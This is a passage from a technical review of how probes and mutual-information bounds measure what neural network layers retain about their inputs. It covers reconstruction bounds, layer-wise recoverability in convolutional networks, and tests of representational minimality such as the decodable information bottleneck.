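Kalburge and Lengyel used the Poisson loss for networks that estimated a hidden quantity from the spike counts of 100 simulated neurons. Their input probe had 200 hidden ReLU units and an output function that kept the predicted counts positive. In another task, a recurrent network tracked a moving quantity through 40 noisy measurements, and they used squared error because the measurements were continuous. A recurrent network updates its hidden layer at every step, so they trained five probes, each to recover the measurement from a different number of steps earlier (0, 1, 2, 4 or 7). They left out the first seven steps of each sequence so that all five probes learned from the same number of measurements.

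### Inverting image classifiers

Input probes for images grew out of attempts to invert image classifiers. Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, started from random noise and adjusted an image until its activations matched those of a given photograph, with a penalty that favoured natural-looking images. They found that several layers retained photographic detail. They also produced five different images from the 1,000 numbers just before the network's output probabilities, all practically equivalent for the network.

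Dosovitskiy and Brox instead trained a second network to output the image, which makes it an input probe as defined here. They applied it to AlexNet, a classifier with five convolutional layers followed by three fully connected ones. The reconstruction error roughly doubled from the last convolutional layer to the first fully connected one, but the blurred reconstructions from the final layers still kept the colours and rough positions of objects. Reconstructions by Mahendran and Vedaldi's method looked sharper but lost both, because that method matches activations rather than pixels.

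Dosovitskiy and Brox also retrained AlexNet's weights together with the decoder to see how much of the image its layers could hold. The reconstruction error from the higher layers fell sharply, so these layers could hold much more of the image than they did in the original classifier.

*Image Reconstruction as a Tool for Feature Analysis* (Allakhverdov, Tarasov et al., 2025) compares two families of image encoders with the same architecture. SigLIP learned only to match images with text, while SigLIP2 also learned to write captions and predict masked parts of its input. Reconstructions from SigLIP2 were closer to the originals at all four image sizes. For images of 224 by 224 pixels, each encoder outputs 150,528 numbers, as many as the image contains, so neither had to discard anything for lack of space. The paper measures closeness by comparing an image encoder's outputs for the original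 and the reconstruction, so its scores are not comparable with R² on pixels.

### Converting reconstruction error into bits

Squared error gives a lower bound on I(X;T). The derivation uses differential entropy, h(X), which is entropy calculated from a probability density. Unlike ordinary entropy, it can be negative and depends on the units of measurement. For continuous X,

I(X;T) = h(X) − h(X|T).

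The probe's error limits how large the second term can be:

1. Given T, the reconstruction g(T) is a constant, and subtracting a constant does not change differential entropy. So h(X|T) = h(X − g(T)|T).
2. Knowing T cannot increase uncertainty on average, so h(X − g(T)|T) ≤ h(X − g(T)).
3. Among all errors with total squared size D, Gaussian errors with the same variance, D/d, in every direction have the highest entropy. So h(X − g(T)) ≤ (d/2) log₂(2πe·D/d).

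Putting these together gives

I(X;T) ≥ h(X) − (d/2) log₂(2πe·D/d).

Changing the units shifts both terms on the right by the same amount, so the bound does not depend on the units. *Distortion bounds and Two-Way Protocols for One-Shot Transmission of Correlated Random Variables* (2013) uses the same steps to derive a limit on how accurately a receiver can reconstruct a transmitted signal.

If X is Gaussian with equal variance in every direction, the bound simplifies to (d/2) log₂(1/(1 − R²)). An R² of 0.75 then guarantees at least 1 bit per input entry. For one entry, this is the formula Ghorbani used to convert R² into bits.

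Other losses give bounds too. *Towards Practical Non-Adversarial Distribution Matching* (2023) proves that entropy minus expected log loss is a lower bound on mutual information when the decoder predicts X, just as it is for Y. This covers the Poisson loss if the calculation includes the ln x! term, which software often omits because it does not affect training. Squared error is a special case because, as *High- and Low-level image component decomposition using VAEs for improved reconstruction* (2019) notes, it is the loss of a decoder that predicts a Gaussian with a fixed variance. Setting that variance to D/d gives the bound above.

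That Gaussian decoder treats the errors in different pixels as independent, which makes the bound loose for images. If T has lost only the overall brightness of a photograph, every pixel is wrong by the same amount, and the decoder counts one missing number as thousands of separate errors. *What Information Does a ResNet Compress?* (2020) avoided this by using PixelCNN++, a decoder that predicts each pixel from T and the pixels already generated. PixelCNN++ can also generate sample images compatible with T. When T was a hidden layer's activations for a picture of a horse, the samples were more varied after 200 passes through the training data than after ten, but still showed a horse.

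Converting error into bits also requires h(X), which nobody knows for photographs. Bourne and Allison (2026), in *From Pixels to Privacy-Sensitive Features*, had to estimate it because they use the inequality in the other direction. They limit how much training can reveal about one person's record and derive the smallest average error any reconstruction of it could achieve. Digital pixels take finitely many values and have no density, so they add a little Gaussian noise in the calculation and subtract its contribution to the error afterwards. They also divide each image into small blocks because the bound can be weak for whole images.

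A researcher can compare the bounds for two layers without knowing h(X), because their difference is (d/2) log₂(D₂/D₁). For an image with 150,528 numbers, a 1% lower error raises the bound by about 1,100 bits. But the difference between two lower bounds does not limit the difference in information, and the layer with the smaller bound may contain more information.

### Why R² and information can disagree

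A Gaussian input with two independent coordinates shows how much the two measures can differ. The coordinates have variances 9 and 1, so the total variance is 10. T is one of the coordinates plus noise. If that coordinate has variance v and the noise has variance n, T carries ½ log₂(1 + v/n) bits about the input and leaves a squared error of vn/(v + n) in that coordinate. The error in the other coordinate is its whole variance.

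| What T observes | I(X;T) | Error in large and small coordinate | R² | Bound from total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small coordinate, noise variance 0.0001 | 6.6 bits | 9 and 0.0001 | 0.10 | −0.6 bits |
| Large coordinate, noise variance 1 | 1.7 bits | 0.9 and 1 | 0.81 | 1.7 bits |

The first representation has four times as much information about X, but its R² makes it look far more compressed. R² measures the share of variance that the probe explains, and the small coordinate has only a tenth of the variance, however precisely T encodes it. Information depends on each coordinate's signal-to-noise ratio, so halving a tiny error adds as many bits as halving a large one.

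The bound works almost perfectly for the second representation and fails completely for the first. It replaces the actual errors with errors of equal size in every direction, which is nearly true of 0.9 and 1 but not of 9 and 0.0001. A researcher who records the errors separately can do better. If C is the covariance matrix of the errors, then

I(X;T) ≥ h(X) − ½ log₂((2πe)ᵈ det C),

which gives the correct 6.6 bits for the first representation. *Mutual Information and Conditional Mean Prediction Error* (2014) also derives a bound from prediction errors that is tighter than the one from average squared error. For a whole image, however, C has billions of entries.

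Most of the pixel variance in photographs comes from overall brightness and large patches of colour rather than fine detail. An R² calculated on pixels therefore mainly measures how much of the coarse layout a layer preserves.

### What a poor reconstruction leaves open

Since the error gives only a lower bound on information, a poor reconstruction does not prove that a layer has erased anything. Furutanpey and Bunte (2026), in *On Task Scope and Information Retention in Source Coding*, give an example with two similar birds, the indigo bunting and the blue grosbeak, which differ in a chestnut patch on the wing. They trained decoders to reconstruct photographs from late layers of ResNet-50, a common image classifier, and the patch became less visible in reconstructions from deeper layers. They then trained classifiers to identify the species, some from the activations and others from the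 reconstructed images. At the last block of layers, the classifiers told the two species apart 93.3% of the time from the activations but only 82.5% from the reconstructions.

The decoder computed the reconstructions from those same activations, so the layer contained information about the species that the reconstructions lost. The wing patch covers few pixels, so reconstructing it accurately does little to reduce the squared error the decoder was trained on. The test used only 60 photographs of the two species, so the gap amounts to six or seven birds, but it appeared at all four depths that Furutanpey and Bunte tested.

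A good reconstruction is stronger evidence, because a probe cannot predict a new input well unless T contains information about it. In a network without noise, that information could in principle be stored in the least significant digits of the activations, where a tiny disturbance would destroy it. *Readout Representation* (2025) recovered images from the lower and middle layers of several models even after large changes to the activations, which is evidence that much of the information is not stored this way.

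Good reconstructions can mislead about which properties a layer encodes. Dosovitskiy and Brox reconstructed colour photographs from descriptors computed from greyscale versions. The probe often coloured grass, trees, sky and sea correctly, because it had learned the usual colours of such textures. Where the content did not predict the colour, it left areas grey or coloured them wrongly. The descriptors do have mutual information with colour by Shannon's definition, since texture predicts colour, but a green lawn in a reconstruction does not show that the layer responds to green.

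### Reconstructing each layer's own input

A reconstruction of the original image from T reflects the combined effect of every layer up to that point. *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi, October 2026) measured the effect of single layers by reconstructing each layer's immediate input. Each score therefore describes the loss at one layer, and a high score at a deep layer does not mean that the original image is recoverable there.

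Spiridonov and colleagues studied convolutional networks, whose layers apply the same filters at every position. A filter's input is a small square patch, often 3 by 3 positions, across all the channels (the grids of numbers that the previous layer produced). With 128 channels, a 3 by 3 patch contains 1,152 numbers, and a layer with 128 filters turns them into 128 numbers. They trained a probe to recover the patch from those outputs alone. The probe's size depends on the patch size and the number of filters, not on the image size, so the method works for large networks.

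"Probe Measures of Sufficiency and Minimality in Trained Neural Networks" reports tests on nine networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The tests used one patch from each of 40,000 images for training and 8,000 for validation. The main probe was linear, and its weights were computed exactly with a formula. The tests compared three versions of each layer: the trained weights, random weights, and weights trained together with the probe to make reconstruction as easy as possible.

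For filters larger than a single position, R² started near 1.0 in seven of the nine networks and dropped to 0.4 or less by the final layer, sometimes to about 0.1. In MobileNetV2 it fell only from 0.99 to 0.66, and in EfficientNet-B0 it rose again at the end, from 0.49 to 0.79. Weights trained for reconstruction gave a higher R² than both other versions in nearly every layer, so the number of filters alone does not explain the losses.

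Depth was an unreliable guide to R² in networks that alternate between different types of layer. In ResNet50, layers that expand the number of channels had an R² of about 1.0 at every depth, while those that reduce it started at 0.84 and declined. A more consistent predictor was what Spiridonov and colleagues call effective compression. They count how many principal components (uncorrelated directions, ranked by variance) account for 98% of the variance in the patches, and divide by the number of filters. Four ResNet50 layers show why this works better than counting the numbers in a patch:

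| Layer in the second stage of ResNet50 | Numbers in patch per filter | Effective compression | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| First block | 9 | 6.9 | 0.52 |
| Second block | 9 | 3.5 | 0.85 |
| Third block | 9 | 6.8 | 0.52 |
| Fourth block | 9 | 7.6 | 0.38 |

The rank correlation between effective compression and R² ranged from −0.55 to −0.91 across the networks. Depth correlated more strongly with R² than effective compression did in VGG16 (−0.97) and GoogLeNet (−0.81), but its correlations in ResNet50 and MobileNetV2 were weak and not statistically significant.

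Part of this relationship arises because the probe is linear. With 128 filters, a linear probe's reconstructions can vary in at most 128 directions, so its R² cannot exceed the share of variance in the 128 largest principal components. Layers whose patches vary in many more directions will score badly whatever they have learned.

Considering only one patch also exaggerates the loss. Neighbouring patches overlap, and a layer with 128 input channels and 128 filters, applied at every position, outputs as many numbers as it receives. Information missing from the outputs at one position may be present in the outputs at neighbouring positions. An R² of 0.38 for a patch therefore does not mean that the layer as a whole has lost 62% of the variance.

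Differences between networks can also come from the inputs to a layer. Spiridonov and colleagues trained VGG16 and ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. In the last layer of VGG16, R² was 0.98 for CIFAR-10 and 0.75 for CIFAR-100, and in ResNet18 it was 0.93 and 0.49. Replacing each layer's trained weights with random ones left the average differences between the datasets almost unchanged, so the differences must come from the layers' inputs. CIFAR-10 has only ten classes to separate, so the earlier layers had probably already reduced their outputs to a few directions, which are easy to recover. If so, the high local score is a sign of compression earlier in the network.

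### What training changes

Subtracting the R² of random weights from that of trained weights removes the effects of a layer's shape and input. Averaged over layers, this difference was negative in 10 of the 13 models (nine ImageNet networks and four trained on CIFAR), so training usually made a layer's input slightly harder to recover. AlexNet had the largest drop, at −0.103. The three positive cases were all versions of ResNet18, and the one trained on CIFAR-10 had the largest gain, at +0.039.

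Most of these averages are small. Spiridonov and colleagues treat effects below about 0.01 as too small to distinguish from the effect of the choice of decoder, and the averages for ResNet50, MobileNetV2 and SqueezeNet are below that. An average near zero can also hide large effects that cancel out. In SqueezeNet, training raised R² by 0.167 in layers that reduce the number of channels and lowered it by 0.130 in those with larger filters.

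To find out which properties of the trained weights matter, Spiridonov and colleagues copied them one at a time into a random layer. They copied the weight matrix's singular vectors, which are its input and output directions, separately from its singular values, which are how strongly it transmits signals along those directions. They also matched how often each output is active, and copied the scale and shift of batch normalisation, which standardises each channel.

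| Property copied from the trained layer | Effect on average R² compared with random weights | Models with this effect |
|---|---|---|
| Singular vectors | Raises it | 11 of 13 |
| Singular values | Lowers it | 13 of 13 |
| How often each output is active | Lowers it | 13 of 13 |
| Batch normalisation scale and shift | Lowers it | 9 of 10 |

These opposing effects explain how training can change a layer a great deal but leave R² almost the same. In ResNet50, copying the singular vectors raised R² by 0.035, copying the singular values lowered it by 0.021 and matching the activity lowered it by 0.022, while training as a whole lowered it by 0.003. Matching the activity probably lowers R² because a ReLU outputs zero for every negative value, so an output that is rarely active carries little information about most patches.

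No single property explained the effect of training in every network. Spiridonov and colleagues decided in advance that, to pass, a property had to account for at least half of the squared differences across a network's layers. Five of the nine ImageNet networks had a property that passed: activity in AlexNet and SqueezeNet, batch normalisation in DenseNet121 and EfficientNet-B0, and singular vectors in MobileNetV2. They tried eight properties or combinations for each network, which increases the chance that one would pass by luck. They describe a pass as consistent with a mechanism, not as proof of one.

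### Tests against exactly calculated information

Spiridonov and colleagues also checked R² in cases simple enough that they could calculate the information exactly. In one test, the inputs were 3-by-3 patches of CIFAR-10 images with every pixel either black or white, so there were at most 512 possible patches. They encoded the patches with small layers of different widths, activation functions and weights, and added noise to the outputs so that the layers would differ in how much information they kept.

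The rank correlation between R² and the share of information retained was 0.85 for a linear decoder, 0.90 for a small nonlinear one and 0.97 for the best possible decoder, across layers that differed widely in size and noise. Comparing trained with random weights is harder because the two layers are otherwise identical. Spiridonov and colleagues therefore took pairs of layers that had the same width, activation function and noise but differed by more than 0.1 bits of information. They counted how often the layer with more information also had the higher R², which would happen half the time by chance.

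| Weights compared with random ones | Linear decoder | Nonlinear decoder | Best possible decoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained to reconstruct the patch | 98.6% | 97.2% | 98.6% |
| Low-rank (reading only a few directions) | 85.4% | 92.4% | 96.2% |
| Orthogonal (reading perpendicular directions) | 75.0% | 83.6% | 91.4% |
| Trained on a classification task | 67.8% | 76.6% | 90.1% |

Agreement was worst for weights trained on a task, which is the case most similar to comparing trained and random layers in the large networks. With the linear decoder used for the main results, R² ranked almost a third of these pairs in the wrong order. The finding that training lowers R² in 10 of 13 models is therefore weak evidence that training reduces information. Even with the best possible decoder, about a tenth of the pairs were ranked wrongly, so a stronger probe would not remove the problem entirely.

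In another test, they replaced real patches with Gaussian ones that had the same covariance as the inputs to four layers of ResNet18. Both the information and the best linear reconstruction then have exact formulas. In the three layers after the first, the trained filters transmitted less information than random filters at every noise level. At the lowest noise level, one of these layers transmitted 206 bits with trained filters and 261 with random ones. But in the other two of these three layers, the trained filters had the higher R² when noise was low.

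This is the disagreement from the two-coordinate example in a more realistic setting. The trained filters captured more of the variance, while the random filters also picked up many low-variance directions, each of which adds bits but hardly affects R². Across four layers and four noise levels, ranking trained and random filters by R² gave the opposite order from ranking them by information in 6 of 16 comparisons. When Spiridonov and colleagues compared random filters with filters that had random directions but the trained filters' singular values, the orders were opposite in 13 of 15 comparisons. Results at different noise levels within a layer tend to move together, so they count this as evidence from four layers rather than 16 independent cases.

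## Measuring minimality by decoding what the task does not need

A reconstruction score covers the whole input, but it depends mainly on the parts that vary most and does not identify what a layer has kept. A more selective test is to train a probe to predict from T one property, N, that the task does not require once Y is known. For a network that only has to tell cats from dogs, N could be the breed. If the probe predicts N from T better than any decoder could from Y alone, T contains more than the task needs.

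### What a minimal representation still reveals

N and Y are usually related, so even a minimal representation contains some information about N. CIFAR-10, for example, has ten equally common classes, numbered 0 to 9. Suppose a network only has to report Y, whether the number is odd or even, and let N be the class itself. H(N) is log₂ 10 = 3.32 bits. Knowing Y leaves five equally likely classes, or log₂ 5 = 2.32 bits of uncertainty, so I(N;Y) is 1 bit. A sufficient layer with exactly 1 bit of information about the class contains nothing about it that the task doesn't need, so only information beyond I(N;Y) counts against minimality.

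This floor follows from the chain rule for mutual information. When the input determines Y and T is sufficient, T determines Y as well. Learning T is then the same as learning Y first and the rest of T afterwards, which gives

I(T;N) = I(N;Y) + I(N;T|Y).

The last term is the excess, the information T provides about N among inputs with the same Y. It is zero when T = Y.

Most trained layers fall slightly short of sufficiency, which makes I(N;Y) too high a floor for I(T;N). If N determines Y, as a class number determines its parity, the excess is exactly I(T;N) − I(T;Y), whether or not T is sufficient. A researcher can therefore train one probe for N and another for Y, then subtract the second result from the first. Both results contain probe error, so the difference can be too high or too low.

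Accuracy also has a floor. One experiment below uses photographs of 277 equally common species from 40 biological families. A decoder given only the family can do no better than guess among that family's species. In a family of n species, the guess is right 1/n of the time, and the family supplies n/277 of the photographs, so it contributes 1/277 to the overall accuracy. The 40 families together contribute 40/277 = 0.144. A species accuracy of 0.144 is therefore no evidence that a layer contains anything beyond the family, even though it is forty times the accuracy of guessing among all 277 species.

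The floor changes when the input leaves Y uncertain, because a sufficient representation may then have to determine the probability of Y. In Sevetlidis's example with S and L, I(L;Y) is zero, but L is unneeded only for a network that just predicts the more likely class.

A probe score clearly above the true floor on new inputs shows that T is not minimal but, as with other probes, a score at the floor does not prove that T is minimal.

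### Colour in the checkerboard task

In the checkerboard task that Kleinman and colleagues used, the network outputs the direction of the target that matches the board's colour. The simplest version has a red and a green target, one on the left and one on the right. They swap sides at random, so the board's colour alone gives no information about the correct direction. A representation can therefore be sufficient for the output without containing any information about colour. The network needs the colour to work out the direction but not afterwards, so colour should be decodable near the input and disappear in later layers.

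It did so in a network with five hidden layers of 10, 7, 5, 4 and 3 units. After 100 epochs (passes through the training data), the last hidden layer had roughly 1 bit of usable information about direction and roughly zero about colour. Because that layer had only three units, Kleinman and colleagues could plot its activations directly. The points for red and green boards overlapped, while those for left and right were separate.

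With ten colours and ten directions, and a network with hidden layers of 100, 20, 20 and 20 units, the last layer again had almost none of the possible 3.32 bits of colour information. With twenty colours and twenty directions, it had a small amount. In both cases, the last layer contained little colour information throughout training, so the network did not have to acquire it there and then discard it.

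The result depended on the starting weights. Kleinman and colleagues first trained the networks to output the colour for 20 epochs, then to output the direction for 80. Colour information declined after the switch but stayed well above zero. In the two-colour network, the representations of red and green boards had merged for one direction but remained separate for the other. The network had adapted its existing representation to the new task without removing all the colour information.

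Longer training on colour left more colour information in the final network and lowered its accuracy on new examples. This fits the idea that minimality helps networks generalise, but the experiment changed the starting weights as a whole, and Kleinman and colleagues note that the weights could have affected both results.

### Fine labels in image classifiers

Photographs have no variable as clean as the checkerboard's colour, so Kleinman and colleagues used class labels at two levels of detail. They trained ResNet-18, an 18-layer image classifier, to classify CIFAR-10 images only by whether their class number was odd or even. This grouping has nothing to do with appearance. Cats, dogs, horses, cars and trucks are odd, while birds, deer, frogs, planes and ships are even. Throughout the network's training, they also trained probes with hidden layers of 200 and 100 units to predict either the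 parity or the exact class from the 512 activations of the network's last hidden layer.

Information about parity rose towards 1 bit. Information about the exact class also rose, although the network never received that label, then fell around epoch 100 until it was no higher than the information about parity. It plausibly rose because recognising cats and trucks is an easy way to learn that both belong to odd-numbered classes. The later fall resembles the compression phase that other researchers had reported from binned estimates of mutual information, though the existence of that phase is disputed.

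The fall occurred only under some training settings. The learning rate controls the size of each weight update, and the table gives its starting value.

| Starting learning rate | Information about the exact class | Validation accuracy on odd or even |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Rises, then falls | 96% |
| 0.075 | Rises, then falls | 96.5% |
| 0.05 | Rises, then falls | 96.8% |
| 0.01 | Rises and stays up | 95.8% |
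| 0.001 | Rises and stays up | 92% |

Batch size, the number of examples processed between updates, mattered too. The unneeded information fell with batches of 64 or 128 examples but not with 256 or more. Kleinman and colleagues conclude that large learning rates and small batches, which add randomness to training, are crucial for learning minimal representations. The evidence that minimal representations improve accuracy is weaker. The network with a learning rate of 0.01 kept the unneeded information and still came within one percentage point of the best accuracy. The much lower accuracy at 0.001 could have other causes, such as slow training.

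Two further tests gave mixed results. All-CNN, a purely convolutional network, showed the same rise and fall on CIFAR-10 but ended slightly above the floor. ResNet-18, trained to predict the 20 groups of similar classes in CIFAR-100, ended close to minimal, with nearly the same information about the class as about the group. However, its information about the class never visibly rose and fell. Kleinman and colleagues suggest that the classes in a group may be so alike that there was little extra to learn, that the training settings did not suit this dataset, or that 500 examples per class were too few.

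They then forced a rise in class information on CIFAR-100 by training the network on the exact classes for the first 20 epochs. Its final accuracy on the groups was 85.6%, compared with 83.5% without this stage. Early training on a variable that the finished network does not need therefore helped here, although it had hurt in the checkerboard task. One difference is that a CIFAR-100 class determines its group, so features that identify the class also identify the group, whereas the colour of a checkerboard gives no information about the direction without the targets.

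These curves measure what a small probe can decode. The fall on CIFAR-10 could mean that the layer erased the differences between cats and trucks, or that those differences became too small for the probe to learn from a few thousand examples.

### Narrow and wide layers

Sevetlidis tested how a layer's width and the network's training target affect what information the layer keeps. The first experiment used data from the example with S and L, in which S determines the more likely class and L determines how likely that class is. The networks received S and L only indirectly, through a list of numbers with a strong trace of S, a weaker trace of L, irrelevant variation and noise. Some networks learned to name the more likely class and others to output its probability, each with either a narrow or a wide final layer. The results are averages over 30 runs with different random starts.

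| Network | Accuracy for S | Accuracy for L | Accuracy for S and L together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on class, narrow | 1.000 | 0.200 | 0.212 |
| Trained on class, wide | 1.000 | 0.313 | 0.373 |
| Trained on probability, narrow | 0.999 | 0.276 | 0.477 |
| Trained on probability, wide | 1.000 | 0.476 | 0.576 |
| Random weights, wide | 0.860 | 0.347 | 0.317 |
| Floor: a decoder that knows only S | 1.000 | 0.200 | 0.200 |

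The narrow network trained on the class was almost exactly at the floor. The wide one performed the task equally well but kept some of L. Training on the probability, which requires L, raised the accuracy of decoding S and L together by 0.266 in narrow layers and 0.203 in wide ones. Some of L survives even in the network with random weights, because the input already contains it. L was slightly easier to decode from that network than from the wide network trained on the class, so training need not have added the L found in the wide network.

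The narrow network trained on probability also shows how a probe can miss information. The probe for L was right only 27.6% of the time, but the probe for both variables was right 47.7% of the time. Any answer that is right about both variables is right about L, so the second probe identified L at least 47.7% of the time. The layer contained much more information about L than the first probe found, likely because the layer arranges inputs by probability. This places L = 5 at both ends of the scale, at 0.05 and 0.95, and a simple probe has difficulty assigning both ends the same answer.

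A probe can even score below the floor. S alone accounts for 76% of the variance of the true probability, so a probe should be able to reach an R² of at least 0.76 on any layer from which S is perfectly decodable. In the networks trained on the class, the probes for the probability reached only 0.715 on the narrow network and 0.726 on the wide one.

The second experiment used iNaturalist, a collection of wildlife photographs with biological labels. Sevetlidis selected 277 species from 106 genera and 40 families, with 30 training and 10 test images per species. Each network started from a ResNet-18 already trained to classify ImageNet photographs. Sevetlidis then trained some networks to classify the photographs by family and others by species, with a final layer of either 64 or 512 units. Linear probes measured what information each layer contained.

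A species probe can choose a species from the wrong family, which makes its overall accuracy hard to compare with the floor. Sevetlidis therefore also calculated accuracy with the probe's answer restricted to species in the true family. This restriction gives the probe Y, so the floor is exactly 0.144.

| Network | Family accuracy | Species accuracy | Species accuracy within the true family |
|---|---|---|---|
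| Before training on this task | 0.746 | 0.462 | not reported |
| Trained on family, 64 units | 0.823 | 0.315 | 0.366 |
| Trained on family, 512 units | 0.789 | 0.429 | 0.498 |
| Trained on species, 64 units | 0.769 | 0.515 | not reported |
| Trained on species, 512 units | 0.781 | 0.542 | 0.625 |

Both networks trained to identify the family had species scores well above the floor, so neither was minimal. The narrow layer kept less information about the species and was slightly better for identifying the family. Limited capacity does not explain its lower species score, because a layer of the same width reached 0.515 when the network was trained to identify the species.

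Most of the species information was probably present before the network was trained on families. A probe could already decode species from the ImageNet network with an accuracy of 0.462, and training on families reduced this only to 0.429 in the wide layer. As in the checkerboard networks that first learned colour, training on a new task did not fully remove information learned from an earlier one. Many image classifiers start from ImageNet weights, so a researcher who finds unneeded information in one should run the same probe on the starting network before concluding that the task training produced it.

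As a control, Sevetlidis shuffled the species labels used to train the probes. Accuracy dropped to between 0.002 and 0.004, about the level of random guessing among 277 species.

### Why no list of unneeded variables is complete

All of these tests depend on the researcher's choice of N. A layer with no information about colour may still have information about shape, position or lighting. The candidates for N are endless, because any function of the input that the task does not need qualifies.

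Even a list that covers every component of the input can miss unneeded information that T keeps. Suppose that the input contains two independent fair bits, N₁ and N₂, that the task does not need, and that T keeps only N₁ xor N₂, which is 1 when they differ. Even a perfect probe can't predict either bit from T better than chance, because each bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the value of T. The excess is still 1 bit. To detect it, a test would have to probe for the combination itself, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of components.

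Named variables can therefore prove that a representation is not minimal, but no number of failures to decode them proves that it is.

### Arbitrary labels within each class

Dubois and colleagues replace the named variables with arbitrary ones. They take all inputs with the same Y, such as all the cats, and give each one a label that has nothing to do with its content. If no decoder in a given class V can learn any such labelling from T, those decoders cannot use T to tell one cat from another.

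Their definition uses every possible labelling. Let T_y be the representation of inputs with the task value y, and let each labelling N assign one of the task's labels to every such input. For cats and dogs, one labelling might call the first cat "dog", the second "cat", the third "dog" and so on. The measure is

average over y of [average over all labellings N of I_V(T_y→N)].

A representation is V-sufficient if it gives decoders in V as much usable information about Y as possible. It is also V-minimal if no other V-sufficient representation has a lower value of this average. Every comparison is between inputs with the same Y, so there is no I(N;Y) to subtract. Dubois and colleagues prove that the lowest value is zero when the input determines Y, and that their definition agrees with the usual one based on mutual information when V contains every possible decoder.

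They call the training objective that follows from this the decodable information bottleneck. It has the same form as the original information bottleneck, with usable information in both terms:

−I_V(T→Y) + β · I_V(T→arbitrary labels).

#### The link with generalisation

The main theorem of Dubois and colleagues connects this measure to performance on new data. If T is V-minimal and V-sufficient, every decoder in V that fits the training data as well as possible also has the lowest possible loss on new data. The argument runs by contradiction:

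1. Suppose that some decoder is perfect on the training examples but gives a wrong or uncertain answer for other inputs of class y.
2. Label each input of class y according to whether it was in the training set. This is one of the arbitrary labellings.
3. The decoder treats some inputs outside the training set differently from all those inside it. A small adjustment to its output therefore turns it into a decoder that predicts the new label better than a constant guess would.
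4. Usable information about this labelling is then above zero, so T was not V-minimal.

The proof assumes that the input determines Y. Dubois and colleagues say that this usually holds in machine-learning datasets, where each example appears once with one label, but not always in the real world. They believe that the theorem holds without this assumption, but the meaning of the measure changes. Two patients who both develop a disease have the same Y, so the arbitrary-label measure counts any difference in their risk as unneeded, even if the network has to output the risk.

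The theorem also requires a finite number of possible inputs, at least one training example of each class, and decoders whose outputs are flexible in certain ways, as neural networks' outputs are. Dubois and colleagues published their paper at the NeurIPS conference, where one reviewer called the assumptions of finite inputs and deterministic labels quite limiting compared with ordinary machine learning. Another reviewer said the choice of decoder class was the method's most vulnerable part, since a poor choice can spoil the representation.

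#### How to compute it

The number of labellings is far too large to try them all. With ten labels and 5,000 images in a class, there are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰. Dubois and colleagues use a handful, which they choose so that they overlap as little as possible:

1. Number the images in each class, starting from zero.
2. Write each number with as many different digits as there are classes. For CIFAR-10, these are ordinary decimal digits.
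3. Treat each digit position as a labelling. Cat number 627 gets the labels 0, 6, 2 and 7.
4. Freeze the network and train one probe per digit position to predict its labels from T, using the same architecture as the layers that follow T.
5. Subtract each probe's log loss from the entropy of its labels, and average the results.

The four digits together identify an image within its class, so probes that predicted all four would have learned to recognise every image.

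To train a network with this objective, the procedure trains the probes alongside it. The probes learn to predict the digits, while the weights of the encoder (the layers up to T) change in the opposite direction, to make the digits harder to predict. However, the encoder can make the probes fail without removing any information, by changing its activations faster than the probes can adapt. To counter this, Dubois and colleagues rescale the activations to a fixed mean and variance and update the probes five times for each encoder update.

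In one experiment, a random handwritten digit was pasted onto each CIFAR-10 image. As β increased, probes became less able to identify the digit from T, although neither the task labels nor the arbitrary labels referred to it. Penalising the decoding of arbitrary labels from T can therefore remove an unneeded variable without anyone having to specify it.

Larger values of β also reduced the gap between training and test performance. But reviewers of the paper by Dubois and colleagues question how well the experiment matches the theorem. According to the theorem, a representation that is minimal among the sufficient ones should give the best test loss. In the experiment, the best test loss came at β = 10, where T had already lost a good deal of usable information about Y. Dubois and colleagues attribute this to a trade-off that appears when the encoder learns from a limited number of examples.

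#### The test on 562 networks

Dubois and colleagues then applied the measure to networks trained in the ordinary way. They trained convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, varying the learning rate, batch size, depth, width, size of T and rate of dropout, a technique that switches off random units during training. They kept the 562 networks whose training loss had fallen to 0.01. These fitted the training data about equally well, so differences in test performance reflected differences in generalisation.

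They compared each network's arbitrary-label measure with its generalisation gap, the difference between its training and test performance. Kendall's rank correlation is the share of network pairs that have the same order on both quantities minus the share that have opposite orders.

| Measure | Correlation with gap in accuracy | Correlation with gap in log loss |
|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary labels, probes like the network's own later layers | 0.471 | 0.498 |
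| Arbitrary labels, larger probes | 0.482 | 0.505 |
| Arbitrary labels, smaller probes | 0.391 | 0.435 |
| Sharpness (how easily small changes to the weights raise the loss) | 0.385 | 0.233 |
| Path norm (a measure of the size of the weights) | 0.347 | 0.357 |

A correlation of 0.471 means that in about 74% of pairs of networks, the one with more decodable arbitrary labels also had the larger gap in accuracy. This correlation was higher than those of the other measures in the same experiment. However, Jiang and colleagues, whose procedure Dubois and colleagues largely followed, had reported 0.484 for sharpness in their own networks.

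A second set of networks covered two datasets and two architectures, and each comparison varied only one training setting. The measure's correlation with the gap in accuracy was 0.63 when weight decay (a penalty on large weights) varied, 0.56 for the learning rate, 0.52 for the size of T, and only 0.06 for dropout. The measure therefore does not track every cause of better generalisation.

Unlike the other probes, these probes learn and are scored on the same training examples, because a new image has no number and so provides no right answer to test them on. The scores therefore measure how easily a probe can memorise arbitrary facts about the images that the network trained on. This is natural to correlate with overfitting, but it is not the same as the amount of unneeded information that T contains about new inputs.

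Probing for arbitrary labels can also miss broad properties. Suppose that half the images in a class of 5,000 were taken indoors, and that a layer's representation T keeps only the class and this one extra bit. A probe for "indoors" finds an excess of 1 bit. Arbitrary labels are unrelated to where a photograph was taken, so their distribution differs between the indoor and outdoor halves only by chance. With ten labels, the expected mutual information is about 9/(2 × 5,000 × ln 2) = 0.0013 bits per labelling, out of 3.32. In theory, any value above zero shows that T is not minimal, but this one is too small to detect in an experiment. Neither test can replace the other, because arbitrary labels detect whether a layer separates individual images, while named variables detect whether it keeps a particular property.

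### When a network needs what it has discarded

Whether a variable is needed depends on the task and the data, and either can change after training. In *Domain Feature Collapse*, Yang, Kar and colleagues (2025) studied classifiers trained on a single kind of image, such as microscope images of colon tissue. Recognising the kind of image does not help these classifiers tell the classes apart, because every training image is of the same kind, but it would help them detect a chest X-ray submitted by mistake.

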